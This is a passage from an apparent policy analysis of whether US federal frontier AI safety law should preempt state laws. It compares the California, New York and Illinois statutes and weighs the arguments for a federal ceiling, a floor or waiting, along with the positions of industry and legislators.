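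Congress could do this separately for each subject. State reporting rules would stay in force until the federal reporting channel opened. State framework rules would stay in force until the Under Secretary had issued minimum requirements and the first federal frameworks were due. Developers who wanted a single national standard would have a strong reason to press the Commerce Department to finish its rules on time.

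## The dispute over a single national rule

Congress can control which state laws a federal statute displaces by drafting it carefully, but it still has to decide whether to displace any. Supporters of a federal ceiling want one set of safety rules for the whole country, while supporters of a floor want states to be free to set stricter ones. The Trump administration has mostly wanted to restrain the states without placing new safety duties on developers.

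### Attempts to override state laws without replacing them

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years, with no federal safety rules to replace them. Forty state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to drop the moratorium. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied it to federal broadband money and negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, but the deal collapsed. On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they knew they had lost. A second attempt, through the defence bill for fiscal year 2026, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

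President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In his executive order of 11 December 2025, he complained of "50 different regulatory regimes" and argued that some state laws forced bias into models or regulated companies beyond the state's borders. The order set up the task force to sue states and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme. Broadband Breakfast reports that Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order and that attorneys general from about 22 other states and the District of Columbia also objected to the federal effort.

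The litigation has produced little. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, but Colorado replaced the law in May 2026 before any court had ruled. The new version relies on notices to consumers. According to Broadband Breakfast, EPIC said it lost "many important safety and testing requirements". The suits may have added to the pressure on Colorado, although its legislators were trying to rewrite the law before anyone sued.

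Private challengers have won when they could rely on an existing federal statute or the Constitution. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes. One required large platforms to block or label the deepfakes, which conflicted with the 1996 statute that protects platforms from liability for users' posts. The other violated the First Amendment. But in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend AB 2013, California's law on training data, while xAI's challenge to it continued.

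None of these cases concerned the three frontier safety laws. The objection in the order to state laws that reach beyond state borders would be difficult to use against those laws without help from Congress, because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from the offspring of tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold there came from other states.

On 20 March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress bar states from regulating AI development, which it described as inherently interstate and important to national security. It also advised Congress against creating a new federal body to make rules for AI. CSIS describes the goal as a light-touch national framework that would displace existing and future state AI laws.

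### The case for a ceiling

A frontier model is a single product for the whole country. If California required developers to remove certain biological data before training, people in Utah would also get the altered model, although they cannot vote for California's legislators. A car maker can affordably build a different version for one state, but a second training run could cost a developer more than $100 million. This is the best principled argument for national rules. It applies most strongly to rules on training and much less to duties to publish documents or report accidents, because these leave the model unchanged.

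The July sponsors emphasised certainty for developers. In a release from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte promises companies "clear rules of the road", and Trahan says the bill would give them "a single, clear national standard to build on". Less than four months later, she proposed letting states exceed that standard.

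King warns that state laws could contradict one another, forcing a company to build separate products for different states or leave some of them. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, made a similar argument at the December panel on preemption. According to Keith, he said that differing rules burden small businesses most and that states could define AI products in incompatible ways. He wants a harmonised national approach, and said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective."

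Schruers's remark suggests testing the industry's case by checking whether one compliance programme can already satisfy all the state frontier laws. If it can, a federal ceiling would do little to make the rules more uniform for the developers those laws cover.

### Do the three frontier laws conflict?

The main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws do not appear to contradict one another. Bullock calls their transparency provisions "substantially identical". The duties differ mostly in how much they require, and a developer can handle those differences by following the strictest version.

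| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | A way to satisfy all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Required | Required | Required | One document covering every listed item |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days, according to CSIS | Report to every state within 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | The same | Required every year from 2028 | One annual audit |
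| Whistleblower protection | Required | Not required | Required | Protect employees everywhere |

A developer still has to deal with three offices, and three attorneys general could interpret the same phrase differently. New York's financial regulator could also write rules that the other states don't follow. These burdens are real, but they are much less serious than having to obey two laws that contradict each other. King does not identify any conflicting provisions in the frontier laws, and the clearest example that Keith reports from Schruers concerns online safety laws, some of which require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal information they would need to do it.

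No developer appears to have published what it spends on complying with the frontier laws, so any estimate has to rest on assumptions. If a company employs 25 people on this work at $400,000 each and pays $5 million for the Illinois audit, it would spend $15 million a year. That is 3 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, where the heavier duties begin, and 0.03 percent for one with $50 billion.

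Most of this money would pay for tests, security and writing that a federal law would also require. If a fifth of the staff's time went on sending similar material to different states, a ceiling would save about $2 million. The July text would also add expenses, since the largest developers would have to pay for an annual audit and an IVO assessment at least every six months. For these companies, a single national rule could easily cost more than the three state laws together.

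The figures usually quoted in this debate are far larger because they cover all state AI laws. CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preempting those laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from an expected rise in AI adoption, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. It does not measure what companies spend on compliance and is almost no use for assessing the frontier laws.

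The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Of the three frontier laws, only California's could have been among them, because New York's governor did not sign the RAISE Act until December and Illinois passed its law in 2026. The other 130 or so covered other subjects. Hospitals, employers and small software companies may well face a confusing mix of state rules on chatbots or automated decisions, but a narrow frontier law would not resolve it.

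Supporters of a ceiling can reply that today's three similar laws may become 20 different ones. Michigan's pending HB 4668 gives this argument some support. CSIS reports that the bill would cover developers based on their spending on computing, with a threshold as low as $5 million for a single model, and would let them decide whether and how to report incidents. Lau and colleagues report that the November elections gave Democrats full control of six more state governments, and they expect that states may move faster than Congress.

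So far, though, state frontier bills have grown more alike as they advanced. CSIS attributes this partly to California's final law, which became a benchmark that New York quickly moved towards. New York dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and no later state bill in the CSIS comparison revived the shutdown requirement in California's SB 1047. The trend could change after a serious incident. For now, conflict between frontier laws is mostly a prediction, and Congress could wait for evidence of it before taking power away from the states.

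### The case for a floor

States have frontier safety laws because Congress has not passed one. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose bill failed this year, told the December panel that states are "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress can copy. The record on audits supports him. Illinois required them, and the June draft of the Great American AI Act then expanded the idea, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted at the time.

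The comparison of states to laboratories has limits. Congress can learn from a state whether companies file reports on time or whether auditors can do the work, but not whether the law prevented a catastrophe, because disasters of this size are so rare that a state with a useless law would probably see none either.

Fiefia's experience also shows that some Republicans resist preemption. Broadband Breakfast recounts that in February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286. A House committee had unanimously supported the bill, but it died in the state senate. In June Fiefia won a primary against a sitting senator with 69.5 percent of the vote. He was also one of the 203 state legislators who signed the letter against the June draft. King, who supports limited preemption, says such criticism led to the much narrower clause in the July text.

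Fiefia told the panel that the federal government should address catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. That division is much like the one in the July text. The position is awkward for him because his own state bill addresses catastrophic risk, but he can reasonably answer that states should step back only after Congress has acted well.

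The argument about changing technology is stronger. In early 2025 few legislators had reason to write rules for a model that could break into a company's network in 32 steps without help. National rules fixed that year would have missed this ability, and rules fixed in 2027 will miss later developments. Bullock expects states to pass laws in the next few years that would have been politically impossible in 2026. If Congress imposes a ceiling, only Congress will be able to pass those laws, and it has passed no frontier safety law.

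A weak federal law could therefore last a long time. Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but opposed it as written partly because it might lock in a "good-but-ultimately-inadequate" system. Congress could amend the law later, but companies that had adapted to it would have reason to resist changes, and the public might assume that the problem had been solved. Federal rules could still become outdated under a floor, but California or New York could respond while Congress did nothing.

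Trahan says the purpose of her November revision is "to create a federal floor", according to Broadband Breakfast. Maloy, the Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI outline, defends a floor as a matter of state autonomy. Ted Lieu would reject a federal ceiling and is drafting his own testing and auditing bill with a floor. Yet in November he asked industry whether it would rather have rules from Washington or from 50 states. His question implies that a good federal law would leave states with little reason to add more. If that is right, a floor would give developers most of the uniformity they want, but they would have to trust 50 legislatures not to add further rules.

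### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want

The leading developers have moved somewhat away from simply asking the federal government to remove state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect companies from state AI rules if they joined a voluntary federal partnership. By June 2026 it was proposing a federal law with annual audits and government evaluation of each frontier model, but no government power to block a release. The following month its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, described a strategy of "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that become a national standard before Congress acts. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took part in negotiations over the Illinois law.

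Reverse federalism could provide the harmony Schruers wants without preemption. It also suits a company that helps to write the first law, because other states are likely to copy that law. For this reason, Rebecca Kern, a reporter quoted in the same article, expects industry to put up less resistance to a federal bill modelled on the state laws. However, a law shaped partly by the companies it regulates may be practical but still require too little of them.

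Anthropic opposed the ten-year moratorium. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the *New York Times* in June 2025 that it was too blunt and would leave the country with neither state action nor a federal policy. He suggested a national transparency standard that could later replace state laws. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 that September but said it would prefer federal rules. Its 2026 draft bill would go beyond transparency by letting the government ask a court to block a dangerous model. Anthropic thus accepts preemption in principle, but only if federal law imposes real duties.

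Google argued more directly for a ceiling in its March 2025 submission to the White House, where it supported preempting state laws that affect frontier models and called this a proper task for the federal government. In 2026 Google DeepMind agreed to let CAISI test its models before release, and Google signed the White House accord in September. Both commitments are voluntary, and neither displaces state law.

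### Federal expertise and classified information

Bullock gives the fullest argument for building federal capacity now. AI could have very serious effects on national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, the country may need demanding regulation, which only the federal government has the staff, money and constitutional authority to carry out. The government has to build the expertise before an emergency. Bullock argues that Illinois's government, even at its best, has only a small fraction of the federal capacity for complex interstate regulation.

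Secrecy strengthens this argument. In 2025 Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear warheads, on a filter that separates dangerous questions about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy or medicine. To judge whether the filter works, an inspector has to know which answers would help a bomb maker, and much of that information is classified by law, so state inspectors generally can't see it. The same problem arises when intelligence agencies know which hacking methods a foreign government lacks. In June the president put the National Security Agency in charge of a voluntary programme to test the cyber abilities of frontier models before release.

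Access to secrets does not guarantee good regulation. The federal rules on DNA screening and cyber incidents were both late, and the July text would provide no money for its new office. Bullock's argument supports funding and staffing a federal regulator at least as much as passing a statute.

It also leaves open the choice between a floor and a ceiling, and Congress has chosen each for different dangerous technologies. Only the federal government may regulate the radiation hazards of nuclear power plants. In December 2007, however, Congress allowed states to set stricter security rules than the federal ones for high-risk chemical plants, unless the two actually conflicted. This floor did not stop federal officials from later checking plant workers against the terrorist watch list, which no state could have done alone.

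Congress let the federal chemical security programme lapse in July 2023. New Jersey did not depend entirely on it, because the state had adopted its own security standards for chemical plants in 2005. The example suggests a sensible division of work for frontier AI, in which federal officials would run the tests that need classified information and states could still require better disclosure, stronger whistleblower protection or faster reports. A state that wanted biological or nuclear testing could accept a federal result instead of demanding the classified information behind it.

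A limited federal ceiling on what states can require developers to disclose would make sense. No state should be able to make a developer publish a classified test or the exact questions that get past a safeguard. Congress could override state law on that point without overriding state deadlines or audits.

### The case for waiting

The White House is the most powerful advocate of holding off on a new federal mandate. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has defended this position in the most detail. He told a House subcommittee in May 2025 that Congress should pause state regulation and rely first on existing laws. Courts can hold companies liable for harmful products, and current agencies can act against fraud, discrimination and unsafe medical devices or cars. In his view, rules should address what people do with AI, not how developers build it, because legislators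 cannot predict a technology that changes so quickly.

Later events give this view some support. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public without being ordered to, and five leading developers now have testing agreements with CAISI. No disclosed AI incident has come near the harm thresholds in the July text. A federal law written in 2026 could also commit the government to the wrong tests or auditors.

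The main difficulty is that existing law mostly acts after an injury. A lawsuit over a faulty car may compensate the victims and lead its maker to be more careful, but no developer could compensate the victims of an attack that killed a million people. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore too weak a deterrent for the largest risks. CSIS adds that the outcome with Mythos depended entirely on the company. No authority could have compelled the decision, and a competitor with the same model could have released it.

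Companies' voluntary safety practices were uneven when outsiders last compared them. A 2025 Future of Life Institute index, cited by CSIS, found that only 3 of 7 companies reported substantial testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. SaferAI, which also rates developers, gave the best company 34 percent for its risk management. Both groups favour stronger safeguards, and some companies have improved since. But Thierer's view holds only if every leading developer is careful.

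Waiting would not keep the federal government from intervening either. The June order restricted Fable 5 without a procedure designed for restricting models. Bullock expects more such decisions if Congress does nothing, which weakens the case for waiting.

An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey cited by Hendrix found that 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Respondents were not asked whether Washington or the states should do more, so both sides of the preemption dispute can cite the result as support.

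### Preemption as the price of a law

The practical argument for a ceiling is that Republicans will not vote for federal duties without one. Bullock writes that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption before persuading Trahan. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, so agreeing to federal audits and incident reports was a considerable concession. Trahan accepted limits on the states in return.

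The elections changed what each side can demand. Kern thinks Democrats may push for stronger safeguards next year instead of accepting the old bargain. In WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, a spokeswoman for Senator Chuck Schumer promises "comprehensive legislation", and John Hickenlooper of Colorado asks for robust outside evaluation. But Democrats still need some Republican votes in the Senate to pass a floor, though fewer than the number of Democratic votes Republicans would need to pass a ceiling.

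Cruz, who led the fight for the moratorium in the Senate, told the same outlet that he hopes both parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress. He did not say what he would want in return. If he and his colleagues insist on a broad ceiling on state regulation, Democrats have little reason to agree, because the state laws they want to protect are already in force or soon will be.

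A smaller concession might be enough for some Republicans. Congress could require every state to accept the same incident report and the same audit, while letting states add questions or set higher standards. Developers would avoid most of the duplicate paperwork from the three laws, and states would lose very little. Schruers has said he wants harmonisation, so industry has a reason to consider the offer. Companies that turned it down would have to explain what else they wanted from a ceiling, and the most likely answer is protection from stricter laws states have not yet written.
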